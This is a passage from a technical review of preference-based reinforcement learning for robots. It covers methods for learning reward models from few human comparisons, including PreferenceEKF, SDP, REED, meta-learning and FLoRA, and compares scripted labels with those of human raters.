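An ensemble represents uncertainty with a handful of networks. Zhou and Biyik instead keep a probability distribution over a network's weights and draw as many reward models from it as they need. After each label, their method, *PreferenceEKF*, updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements.

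A filter over all the weights would be expensive, because it has to store how the uncertainty in every weight relates to that in every other. With 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units, a reward network has 5,377 weights and the filter would need a table of about 29 million numbers. *PreferenceEKF* restricts the weights to 200 directions, which takes only 40,000. It works as follows:

1. It trains one network on eight labelled comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way.
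2. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, extracts from the snapshots the 200 main directions in which the weights moved.
3. The filter starts with a bell-shaped distribution over positions along these directions, centred on the last snapshot.
4. The algorithm draws 100 reward models from the distribution and asks about the pair with the highest information gain.
5. The filter compares the label with its prediction, moves the centre of the distribution to reduce the error, and narrows the distribution in the directions that the label informs. Then it returns to step 4.

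A version with a single direction shows how the last step works. Let m be the centre of the distribution, v its variance, and h the change in the predicted probability per unit of movement. With a label y of 1 or 0, a prediction P and a noise setting n for unreliable labels, the update is

K = v · h / (h² · v + n), new m = m + K · (y − P), new v = v · (1 − K · h).

Zhou and Biyik set both the starting variance and the noise to 0.07. If P is 0.5 and h is 1, then K is 0.5, so a label of 1 moves the centre by 0.25 and halves the variance.

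The movement shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain, because h is proportional to P · (1 − P). At P = 0.98, h falls to 0.08, and a label that confirms the prediction moves the centre by less than 0.002. The filter therefore has little of the standard loss's tendency to keep enlarging margins. But a label of 0, which contradicts the prediction, moves the centre by only 0.08, less than a third as far as a label on an undecided pair. A filter that gives a wrong prediction high probability may therefore be slow to recover, although *PreferenceEKF* repeats the calculation five times for each label, which could help.

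The noise settings also need care. Zhou and Biyik found that with a large starting variance and little assumed noise, performance on held-out comparisons improved over the first few labels and then steadily declined, a clear sign of overfitting. With the opposite settings, the model hardly learned.

### Results with 60 comparisons

Zhou and Biyik tested *PreferenceEKF* on 12 D4RL datasets, which cover walking and running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method received the eight initial comparisons and 60 more, chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program supplied the labels, of which roughly 5% to 15% were wrong. The test set was another 3,000 pairs.

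The alternatives to *PreferenceEKF* were an ensemble of five networks and three methods that, like *PreferenceEKF*, can produce many models from one. Dropout, when left on during prediction, uses a slightly different network for each prediction. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around a trained network's weights. Last-layer sampling trains most of the network normally, then draws many versions of the final layer using a random sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo.

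The table compares the methods by the area under their log-likelihood curves, which is roughly the average held-out score during labelling. Each dataset had 12 runs.

| Method | Gain from choosing pairs instead of drawing them at random | *PreferenceEKF*'s lead when both choose pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *PreferenceEKF* | 0.01 | Not applicable |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.25 |
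| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | 0.01 |

*PreferenceEKF* clearly beat the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, but its lead over last-layer sampling could be due to chance. Choosing the pairs well improved the ensemble more than twice as much as replacing it with *PreferenceEKF* did. Choosing pairs did not significantly improve *PreferenceEKF*, so its advantage must come mainly from how it learns from the labels. It was often ahead before the 60 comparisons began, and Zhou and Biyik suggest it overfits the eight initial comparisons less. It also stayed ahead when every method used only five models.

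Confidence matters too, because pseudo-labelling and the choice of pairs both depend on it. On one walker dataset, *PreferenceEKF* had the lowest expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy. The ensemble with chosen pairs had a slightly better Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual answers. Both results come from three runs.

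The speed difference is much larger. Training took 12 minutes with *PreferenceEKF*, about five times as long with the ensemble, 355 minutes with the Laplace approximation and 780 minutes with last-layer sampling. The filter processes each label once, while the other methods retrain on all the labels whenever a new one arrives. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to roughly as much computation as the filter, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn the preferences.

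*PreferenceEKF* can also miss errors, because all its sampled models share the same starting network and their weights differ only along 200 directions. If the warm-up training never moved the weights in a direction that would correct an error, all the samples can make that error, just as all the members of an ensemble can. Its single bell-shaped distribution also suits one rater better than several with different tastes, and none of the methods did well on crowd-sourced labels.

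The better predictions didn't lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies offline, with five runs per dataset. Policies from all five methods performed similarly, either matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward. Some offline datasets yield a good policy with almost any reward, which could hide differences between the reward models. They claim only that their method learns rewards efficiently, not that it produces stronger policies.

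## How much can pretraining save in human labels?

With the remedies described so far, the reward model still has random weights when the first labels arrive. *PEBBLE*'s exploration phase gives the rater more varied clips but does not train the reward network. The network must then learn everything about the task and the robot's movements from a few hundred labels. Pretraining lets it learn part of this beforehand, from data that need no new human labels.

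The table sorts the methods by what the model has learned before the first label on the new task, from least to most.

| What the model has learned | Where it learned this | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| That aimless behaviour is bad | Random or failed runs | The runs really are poor |
| How actions change the robot's state | The robot's own unlabelled experience | The experience is varied |
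| What the rewards of earlier tasks have in common | Labelled comparisons from those tasks | The new task resembles them |
| A complete reward for the same task | An earlier reward model | The new preferences change it only a little |
| What progress on a described task looks like | Videos of many robots | The new task resembles the videos |

### Marking poor behaviour with the lowest reward

A robot that moves at random almost never does its task well, so its behaviour is bad whatever the rater wants. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into free training data. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training or SDP, works as follows:

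1. A random policy runs for 50,000 steps, and the method gives every step the lowest reward the environment can pay, which is zero in their tasks.
2. The reward model trains to predict zero for these steps, by minimising the squared error.
3. The same steps go into the policy's replay buffer. The policy trains on them for a while and acts in the environment, which changes its behaviour.
4. The rater compares clips of the new behaviour only, and ordinary preference learning begins.

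A network could pass the second stage by setting all its weights to zero, without learning anything about the robot. Muslimani and Taylor tried this shortcut on the walker, and the policy did much worse. The policy also did worse when they pretrained the network on random numbers instead of real states and actions. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning what the robot's poor behaviour looks like.

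They added SDP to *PEBBLE*, *SURF*, *Meta-Reward-Net* and the disagreement bonus of Liang, Shu and colleagues, and tested it on nine simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. The versions without SDP received the same random data, but without the zero labels. The table shows some of the results for *PEBBLE*, with 95% confidence intervals from five runs. Results are returns for the first three tasks and success rates for the others.

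| Task | Labels | *PEBBLE* | *PEBBLE* with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 48 | 226 ± 136 | 534 ± 58 |
| Walker Walk | 100 | 174 ± 100 | 490 ± 50 |
| Cheetah Run | 200 | 583 ± 68 | 705 ± 102 |
| Window Open | 200 | 34% ± 37 | 54% ± 26 |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38% ± 30 | 80% ± 8 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4% ± 7 | 36% ± 25 |

In 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, SDP significantly improved the final performance or the average over training. With two tests per combination at the 5% level, chance would produce about four significant results, so the overall benefit is real. Muslimani and Taylor also report that SDP never significantly hurt performance, but their p-values match one-sided tests, which can detect improvement but not harm. On Door Lock, for example, SDP lowered the success rate of the disagreement bonus from 62% to 40%, with a p-value of 0.79. A two-sided test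 would give about 0.41, so this drop may well be chance.

With labels from sixteen people, SDP also significantly outperformed *PEBBLE* on two tasks, in final performance or in average performance over training. The participants trained either a simulated pendulum with 40 comparisons or a pole-balancing cart with 48.

SDP assumes that every step of the pretraining data earns close to the lowest possible reward. When Muslimani and Taylor instead used data from a fully trained cheetah, the method failed because it trained the reward model to give good running the lowest reward. Data from half-trained policies for related tasks, which scored 15% to 20% of a full score, worked about as well as random data from the task itself. The method must start to do harm somewhere between these extremes, and a laboratory's old failed runs could easily be in that range. For example, a run fails if the arm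 reaches the button correctly but slips off at the last moment, even though most of its steps were right. Human labels can correct the zero rewards later if the algorithm also rescores the replay buffer. Performance suffered when the researchers left the zeros in the buffer unchanged.

### Learning what actions do

Random behaviour also shows how the robot's body responds to commands, which SDP doesn't use directly. An ordinary reward network scores each state and action without information about what happens next. If two slightly different arm movements both press the button, the network has to learn separately that each is good, unless it already represents them similarly.

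REED, short for Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics, teaches the network the effects of actions first. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, train it in four stages:

1. One small network encodes the state as a list of numbers, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two codes.
2. A simple layer predicts the code of the next state from the combined code. The networks train on every step in the replay buffer, with no labels.
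3. The reward model takes over these networks and adds a single linear layer, which it fits to the rater's comparisons.
4. Before each new labelling session, the method repeats the prediction training on all the experience collected since.

After pretraining, two movements with the same result tend to get similar codes, so a label for one also informs the score of the other. The number of human comparisons stays the same, but the part of the network that encodes states and actions can learn from all of the robot's experience.

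Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses for the prediction task. The distillation loss trains the model to predict a code that points in the same direction as the true one. The contrastive loss trains it to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates. The table gives returns as a share of those of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training and over ten runs. An error-free scripted teacher provided the labels.

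| Task | *PEBBLE*, 50 labels | REED distillation, 50 | REED contrastive, 50 | *Meta-Reward-Net*, 50 | *PEBBLE*, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped Walk | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

According to the paper's abstract, REED recovers 83% and 66% of the true-reward performance with 50 labels, against 38% and 21% for existing approaches. The 38% and 21% are *PEBBLE*'s results on Quadruped Walk and Walker Walk, and the 66% is REED's on Walker Walk. But in the results table, the 83% on Quadruped Walk is *Meta-Reward-Net*'s, and REED reaches at most 65% on that task. The paper's discussion has a different range, 65% to 85%. Unless the table's columns are mixed up, the 83% in the abstract is a competitor's result.

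According to the abstract, 50 labels with REED also match 500 with earlier methods on these three tasks. The table clearly supports this only for the distillation version on Quadruped Walk. On the other two tasks, REED with 50 labels scores 0.08 and 0.16 below *PEBBLE* with 500, but results vary so much between runs that both gaps could be chance. A tenfold saving is therefore plausible for these walking and running tasks but not established. REED's advantage over *PEBBLE* at 50 labels is much clearer on Walker Walk and Cheetah Run.

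Any extra training task might reduce overfitting just by giving the network something else to fit. To test this, Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one based on altered images. On the walker with 50 labels, *PEBBLE* scored 5.6% with this task and 5.5% without it, so the gain from REED seems to come from learning the effects of actions.

REED needs varied experience, and it helps less on Meta-World, where successive observations look much alike. With 2,500 labels, the contrastive version raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 on Button Press and from 0.15 to 0.21 on Sweep Into. With 10,000 labels on Button Press, it made no difference. The distillation version collapsed on both tasks, meaning it learned to give every state the same code. Its predictions then always point in the same direction as their targets, so the loss is as low as possible, but the reward model can no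 longer tell states apart. The contrastive loss guards against this because identical codes make it impossible to pick out the true next state. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that a buffer full of near-repetitions makes the network overfit to the prediction task.

### Learning to learn from earlier tasks

A robot that has already learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer labels for doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks. A single reward can't suit all of these tasks, because what is good for one may be wrong for another. They therefore use MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), an algorithm that looks for starting weights from which a small update produces a good model for any one task. Its training rule is

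ψ ← ψ − β · ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ − α · ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ).

ψ is the starting weights, Dᵢ the comparisons from earlier task i, L the preference loss, and α and β the step sizes. The expression inside the outer L is the model after one trial update on task i. The rule therefore lowers the loss after that update, whereas ordinary pretraining lowers the loss before it.

A small example shows how MAML differs from ordinary pretraining. In this example, the reward is a · b · x, where x is the gripper's position from left to right and a and b are weights in two layers of the network. The rater prefers the gripper further right in half of the earlier tasks and further left in the other half. The best ordinary pretraining can do is set b to 0, which ignores the position and gives a loss of 0.69 on every task whatever the value of a. Now a rater on a new task prefers a clip in which the gripper is one unit further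 right. An update with step size 0.1 raises b by 0.05 · a, so the pair's margin becomes 0.05 · a². The predicted probability of the rater's choice rises from 0.50 to only 0.51 if a is 1, but to 0.61 if a is 3. MAML trains for low loss after such an update, so it favours the larger a. This makes the network sensitive to the gripper's position, which mattered in all the earlier tasks, and the new labels determine which direction earns more reward.

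After every labelling session on the new task, the method discards the adapted model and adapts the pretrained weights again, using all the labels collected so far. It stops once the model predicts 95% of the labels correctly, and switches to ordinary training if 40 updates aren't enough. Short training from a fixed starting point also limits memorisation, much as early stopping does. When Hejna and Sadigh used the pretrained weights only to start the first session and then trained normally, the policies were generally better than *PEBBLE*'s but worse than with repeated adaptation.

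### What the 20-fold saving compares

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a reward model on ten Meta-World tasks with 25 variations each. A program used the true reward to label 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. They then tested the model on six new tasks, with five runs per task and a scripted teacher. For each task, they allowed one-twentieth of the largest number of labels used in the original *PEBBLE* experiments, which came to 200 for closing a window or a door and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a target area. With these budgets, the method matched a policy trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press, while *PEBBLE* couldn't learn a meaningful policy.

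The factor of 20 was thus chosen in advance and doesn't measure how many labels each method needs. It may be too low, since the pretrained model did nearly as well on three of the tasks with half the labels. But it may also be too high, since *PEBBLE* often succeeded with far fewer labels than its largest budget in experiments by Liang, Shu and colleagues.

| Task | Few-shot method | *PEBBLE*, largest budget | *PEBBLE* in Liang, Shu and colleagues' runs |
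|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 | 500 (86% success) |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | 500 (80%) |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 | 2,500 (64%) |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 (94%) |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 5,000 (80%) |

By this measure, pretraining reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. The comparison is rough, because the few-shot method often came closer to 100% success and the two sets of experiments used different settings. For example, Hejna and Sadigh left out *PEBBLE*'s exploration phase, which they found helped little on manipulation tasks.

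The saving was larger in a running task. The researchers pretrained on ten target speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second, then set a new target of 1.5 for the simulated cheetah. About 100 labels were enough, while *PEBBLE* fell far short with 1,000. The new speed lies between speeds used in pretraining, so the earlier tasks were very closely related to the new one.

### Real users and a Franka arm

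Hejna and Sadigh also had a person train the policies. An expert who knew the method and the simulated tasks gave 36 to 100 comparisons per policy, including skipped pairs. With 64 comparisons, the pretrained model learned to close a window, but *PEBBLE* didn't. Pretraining also made the pairs easier to judge, because it led the robot to handle objects early on. The clips might show a closed window and an open one, while *PEBBLE*'s showed two nearly identical arm positions. Four users then trained a simple two-joint arm with 48 comparisons each, and all four got better results with pretraining.

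Pretraining worked less well for closing a door. With 100 human labels, *PEBBLE* made some progress, probably by slamming the arm into the door. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, as earlier tasks had required. Hejna and Sadigh describe this as over-regularisation, in which the pretrained model stays too close to what it learned from earlier tasks. For a task very unlike the earlier ones, they expect training from scratch to work better.

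The tests on a real Franka Panda arm used no human labels. The reward and the policy were both trained in simulation, with 200 scripted labels for moving the gripper to a point and 2,000 for pushing a block to one. The researchers then ran the trained policies on the arm, and the table gives the average final distance from the goal.

| Task | Few-shot method | *PEBBLE* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
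| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Pretraining helped in every case, but none of these averages meets the researchers' threshold for success, which was 2.5 cm for a reach and 5 cm for a push. Part of the error comes from the transfer from simulation to the real arm, which affects both methods.

### Changing a finished reward without erasing it

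Sometimes the robot can already do the task and its user only wants it done differently, as with Marta and colleagues' drawer-closing arm. Retraining damaged the arm's original reward, an effect they call catastrophic reward forgetting.

Their remedy, FLoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction beside them. It borrows this technique, low-rank adaptation, from language models. For a layer with weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses

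W + B · A,

where A has only r rows and B only r columns. The number r is called the rank. With a rank of 1, A reduces the layer's whole input to a single number, perhaps something like how far left the gripper is, and B spreads that number over the layer's outputs. The correction can't respond to anything else about the input. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original before the first update.

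Marta and colleagues used corrections of rank 16. In a layer of 256 by 256 weights, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 65,536 to 8,192. For the button-pressing network with 43 inputs, corrections to the three hidden layers would have about 21,000 weights, compared with 143,000 for the full network. With 200 labels, that is still more than 100 weights per label, so the corrections can also overfit, though they have fewer ways to damage the rest of the reward.

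The table compares FLoRA with retraining the whole reward model on six simulated tasks, using the smaller of the two label budgets for each task. A program supplied the labels and got about 10% of them wrong. Each number is an average over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Labels | Original task, FLoRA | Original task, full retraining | Style, FLoRA | Style, full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
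| Drawer Close | 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Button Press | 200 | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Button Press Wall | 200 | 1,134 | 393 | −14 | −18 |
| Walker | 50 | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |
| Cheetah | 20 | 429 | 210 | −92 | −56 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 166 | 99 | 861 | 806 |

FLoRA preserved the original task better every time, but full retraining learned the new style better on three of the six tasks. With more labels, from 50 to 400, FLoRA learned the style better on five of the six. A restricted correction thus seems to protect the old reward but to learn the new preference somewhat less well when labels are fewest. Adding *SURF*'s cropping and pseudo-labels reduced this disadvantage. With 20 labels on the cheetah, the style score rose from −92 to −32 and the original score from 429 to 487.

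Marta and colleagues also tried the method on two real robots, again with labels from a program. A four-legged Spot robot had to follow a person while keeping to one side, and a Franka arm had to close a drawer slowly. Spot completed the task in 65% of 20 attempts with FLoRA, 75% with *SURF* and 10% with full retraining, but it had near-collisions in 40% of attempts with *SURF*, compared with 10% with FLoRA. The arm pushed the drawer 2.6 cm with FLoRA, 1.4 cm with *SURF* and 0.05 cm with full retraining. None of the three methods closed it, because the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

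FLoRA depends on a reward model that is already right about most of the task. If the user wants something very different, a small correction may not be enough even at a high rank, and protecting the original reward then preserves its mistakes. The best rank probably also varies by task, and choosing it requires a way to evaluate the resulting policies.

### Reward models trained on many robots

Since 2025, several groups have trained general reward models that take a video and a written instruction and estimate how well the robot is doing. These models build on vision-language models and, unlike the off-the-shelf ones that replace raters, are trained further on robot data. Someone with a new task can then start with no comparisons.

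Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model with about four billion weights on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. (They aren't the team behind the disagreement bonus.) For a successful recording, the training target at each moment is the share of the video that has passed, so the model should estimate progress of 0.5 halfway through. This doesn't work for failed attempts, where progress may rise and fall. The model therefore also learns from comparisons, which the researchers create without human raters:

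- They pair a successful attempt with a failed one, or with one that got less far, and mark the better attempt as preferred.
- They pair videos of two different tasks and prefer the one that matches the instruction.
- They play part of a successful video backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work, and prefer the original.

Each video in a pair supplies eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality. On recordings from six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions, *Robometer* ranked attempts 14% better on average than earlier general models and was 32% better at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Depending on the application, robots that learned with *Robometer* succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that learned with the best alternative. Liang and colleagues found that the comparisons improved the model even when all the recordings showed successful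 attempts, and that adding recordings of failures improved it further.

Most collections of robot data contain few failures, so *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates them from successful videos. It keeps the video but changes the instruction, so that the video shows the wrong task or a near miss. It also cuts videos off early and lowers their scores to match, which makes them useful examples of partial progress. *SURF* crops clips too, but leaves their labels unchanged.

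Lee and colleagues trained two models on 45,000 scored recordings and compared 22 vision-language models on 2,831 other recordings, covering 14 types of robot. Their own models ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones, but no model did well on every task. A real robot then learned better with rewards from their larger model than with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's vision-language model for robotics. It learned best with rewards from a person, so pretraining hadn't fully replaced human feedback, at least for these tasks.

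Other models need some information about the new task. According to Liang and colleagues, Robo-Dopamine takes a picture of the goal and needs one-shot fine-tuning for each task. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes *ReWiND* as learning from a few demonstrations and creating failures by rewinding them. New models are appearing quickly, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two more from the summer of 2026, SARM2 and DenseReward.

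The savings from these models are hard to state as a number of comparisons because Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues mainly measure them against other automatic reward models, not against a reward model trained on 100 or 1,000 human labels for the same task. The models' training also builds in assumptions that may not hold for a new task. If progress always rises steadily in the successful videos, the model may score a robot too low when it has to put an object down and pick it up again. An instruction such as "close the drawer" also doesn't specify that this user wants it closed slowly, so preferences like that still have to come from a longer instruction or the user's own comparisons.

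## Do results from simulated raters hold for real people and real robots?

Scripted teachers supplied the labels in most of the experiments so far. Real users differ from them in ways that affect overfitting, because a flexible network can fit a person's mistakes and changes of mind as easily as what they actually want. Studies that use human labels suggest that results from scripted teachers predict the early stages of training fairly well but can overstate how good the final policy would be with real raters.

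### What a scripted teacher leaves out

The flawed teachers in Lee, Smith and colleagues' benchmark imitate mistakes, ties and skipped pairs, but by fixed rules. The mistake teacher flips 10% of its labels at random, so it is as likely to mislabel an obvious pair as a close one. People find close pairs harder to judge, and these become more common as the policy improves. The usual error-free teacher declares a tie only if the two clips' reward sums are exactly equal, so it picks a winner even between two clips of aimless twitching that no person could rank.

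People's standards also change. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Torne, Mahajan and colleagues collected preferences over several rounds while a robot arm learned to fold shorts. At first the raters mostly judged whether each fold happened. Once folding was reliable, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment. A quick but wrinkled fold could therefore win a comparison in an early round and lose a similar one later, and a reward model trained on both would have to fit contradictory labels.

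A rater's judgement can also depend on things that aren't in the clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected people's preferences. For example, someone who trusts a robot might prefer the clip in which it takes a short path past a glass, while someone who expects it to slip might prefer the detour. Simple interventions changed these beliefs, so the instructions raters receive may affect the reward a model learns.

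Finally, two careful people can disagree without either being wrong, for example because one cares more about speed and the other about a gentle touch. If 70% of raters prefer clip A, a single reward model does best by predicting a 0.7 probability that A is preferred. Its average loss on that pair is then 0.61, not much better than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 0.5, and more labels can't lower it.

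### Why a wrong label does more harm in a small set

Even if a set of 100 labels and a set of 10,000 contain the same share of mistakes, the larger set can have enough correct labels on similar clips to outweigh the wrong ones. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. If only one label covers a certain kind of behaviour, the model has a 10% chance of learning the wrong order. With three independent labels, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five, 0.9%.

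The loss function makes an isolated mistake worse. If nine labels on nearly identical pairs favour A and one favours B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.9, which is a margin of 2.2. If the wrong label is the only one for that kind of pair, no correct labels counteract it, and training keeps enlarging the margin in the wrong direction.

Wrong labels also have more effect as training goes on. When the model gives A a probability of 0.98, the slope of the loss is −0.02 for a label that favours A and −0.98 for one that favours B, so one wrong label for B has as much effect as 49 correct labels for A. A large network can usually fit both the correct labels and the wrong one by using some detail that distinguishes the mislabelled pair.

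### Filtering and flipping suspect labels

*RIME* tries to catch wrong labels before the network memorises them. Like Ghosh and colleagues' method for labels from a vision-language model, it keeps labels with low loss and reverses those with very high loss. It leaves out the rest, whereas their method sends some of them to a person.

Suppose the limits on the loss are 1 and 5. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 and the algorithm keeps the label. At a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6 and the algorithm ignores the label for now. At 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the algorithm flips the label.

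Like pseudo-labels, the filter is risky because it relies on the model it is meant to protect. In the earlier hovering example, the human label that would correct the model has a loss of 6.0, so the filter would reverse that label under the limits above.

Such errors can accumulate, because the model trains on the labels it selected and then uses what it learned to select more. *RIME* therefore starts with a pretrained reward model instead of random weights, which should make the first selections less arbitrary. But even a good filter handles random mistakes better than biases that raters share. If raters consistently favour one kind of clip for the wrong reason, the model can learn the pattern, and the biased labels then have a low loss.

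### A direct comparison with 50 raters per pair

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared scripted labels with human ones on a simulated walker learning to stand, walk and run. For each task, the team, which also developed REED, trained policies on the true reward, on a reward learned from an error-free scripted teacher and on a reward learned from people. The learned rewards used 1,000 comparisons, collected in ten rounds of 100, and REED's pretraining on the effects of actions.

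The human labels came from a crowd. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, choosing one clip, a tie or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped pairs for which most people couldn't tell, which never removed more than 27 pairs in a round. They then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random, and repeated the draw to produce ten versions of the training set.

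Over three tasks, this adds up to about 300,000 individual judgements, far more than any single user could supply. Majority voting also makes the labels more accurate. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 50 raters is right about 90% of the time. The study therefore compares a scripted teacher with a crowd's majority vote, and one person's labels would probably be noisier.

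The table gives each policy's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward. The last labels arrived at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000.

| Task | People, to step 190,000 | Scripted, to step 190,000 | People, afterwards | Scripted, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

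Scripted labels and people's labels worked equally well while labels were still arriving. Once labels stopped arriving, the scripted ones did better on every task, by 0.35 on standing and by 0.11 and 0.07 on the others. Judging by the scripted results alone, one would expect a nearly perfect standing policy, but people's labels produced one that earned about three-fifths of the full return.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to tell clips apart once the robot has nearly mastered the task, so the reward they teach doesn't generalise to the best behaviour. The labels for walking fit this explanation, because human and scripted answers agreed less in the last two rounds. But agreement on standing and running rose slightly late in training, even though standing had by far the largest gap in performance and the lowest agreement overall.

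The measure also favours the scripted teacher, because its labels came from the same true reward used to score the policies. The human raters may have wanted something slightly different. The policy they trained to walk ended up running, with both feet leaving the ground, which shows that a high score on the simulator's reward isn't the same as a good walk.

In the first round, people did better than the scripted teacher. All the policies had behaved identically up to that point, so both kinds of rater could label the same clips. After 20,000 more training steps, the policies with human labels reached 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 of the true-reward return on standing, walking and running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for scripted labels. A policy trained on the true reward has also learned little by then, so the 1.01 doesn't mean that the robot ran well. People may have done better because they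 can call two aimless clips a tie, while the scripted teacher picks a winner based on a tiny difference in reward, which the network then has to fit.

Keeping only the pairs on which raters strongly agreed did not meaningfully improve the policies. Any method that discards doubtful labels may have the same problem, because the pairs that everyone agrees on are often easy, and a reward model may already predict them correctly.

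### Human labels on recorded behaviour

Offline learning allows a cleaner comparison between reward models because the clips don't depend on the policy. Changyeon Kim and colleagues collected human preferences for *Preference Transformer* (2023), whose reward model is a transformer and can take a clip's whole history into account. Bai and colleagues used those preferences to test *STAR* on 12 datasets. The table shows two of the datasets and the averages for each group. A score of 100 means expert performance, except on the robot-arm tasks, where scores are success rates. The true-reward results come from IQL, a standard offline algorithm.

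| Data | True reward | Plain network | Transformer | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 11.6 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 73.1 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Locomotion, four datasets | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 91.5 |
| Ant in a maze, four datasets | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| Robot arm, four datasets | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

The first row shows how much the choice of reward model can matter with human labels. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and its medium-replay dataset contains experience from a policy that was still learning. With 500 human comparisons, the plain network scored 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3, so its results must have varied widely. The transformer scored 84.5 with a standard deviation of 4.1, about the same as the true reward.

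The labels must therefore contain enough information for a good policy, and the plain network failed to extract it. That failure is consistent with overfitting, but the transformer may also suit human judgement better. A rater watches the whole clip and may react to something that depends on earlier steps, which a network that scores each step separately can't represent. The table also has no results for scripted labels on the same clips, so we can't tell whether the plain network would have failed with those too. On the walker data, the plain network did about as well as the true reward, so it doesn't always fail with human labels.

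The paper reports a 29.7% average improvement over earlier methods on the hopper, walker and maze data, but its table supports a smaller figure. *STAR* averages 75.1 over those eight datasets, which is 13% higher than the transformer (66.5) and 4% higher than *DTR* (72.3), the best earlier method. On the robot-arm tasks, *IPL*, which learns without a separate reward model, did slightly better than *STAR*. Bai and colleagues also say they trained only *STAR* and *IPL*, so the comparisons with the other methods are indirect.

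They also used human feedback to teach simulated robots four new skills: a marching walk with a lowered body, a prowling gait and a high jump for the cheetah, and a backflip for the hopper. Each skill took only 50 human comparisons, which would take about three or four minutes to judge at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

These demonstrations show that 50 comparisons can be enough to teach a striking behaviour, at least with a simulated robot and a rater who knows what to look for. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether *STAR*'s two remedies were necessary, because *PEBBLE* might have learned the same skills from the same number of labels. We also can't tell from successful examples how often the method fails. A fairer test would have several raters use each method with the same goal and number of comparisons, then have other people judge the results without knowing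 which method produced them.

### Crowd labels and recordings from real arms

Zhou and Biyik replaced the scripted labels in their *PreferenceEKF* experiments with crowd-sourced ones on 12 tasks, with five runs each. None of the five methods predicted the held-out labels well, and actively choosing which pairs to label didn't help any of them. It had clearly improved the ensemble with scripted labels, so part of the benefit of active learning may disappear with a mixed group of raters.

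Zhou and Biyik suspect that the raters had different preferences, which a single reward can't represent. Their experiment doesn't rule out that raters made ordinary mistakes or reacted to something the robot didn't measure. Labels from one person at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

Their test on real robot data went better, but no person compared any clips. They used recordings from five WidowX arms doing tasks such as putting a blue block into a bowl, paired each successful attempt with a failed one, and counted the success as preferred. Only three tasks had enough successes and failures. Over 12 runs per task, *PreferenceEKF* and last-layer sampling gave the best predictions.

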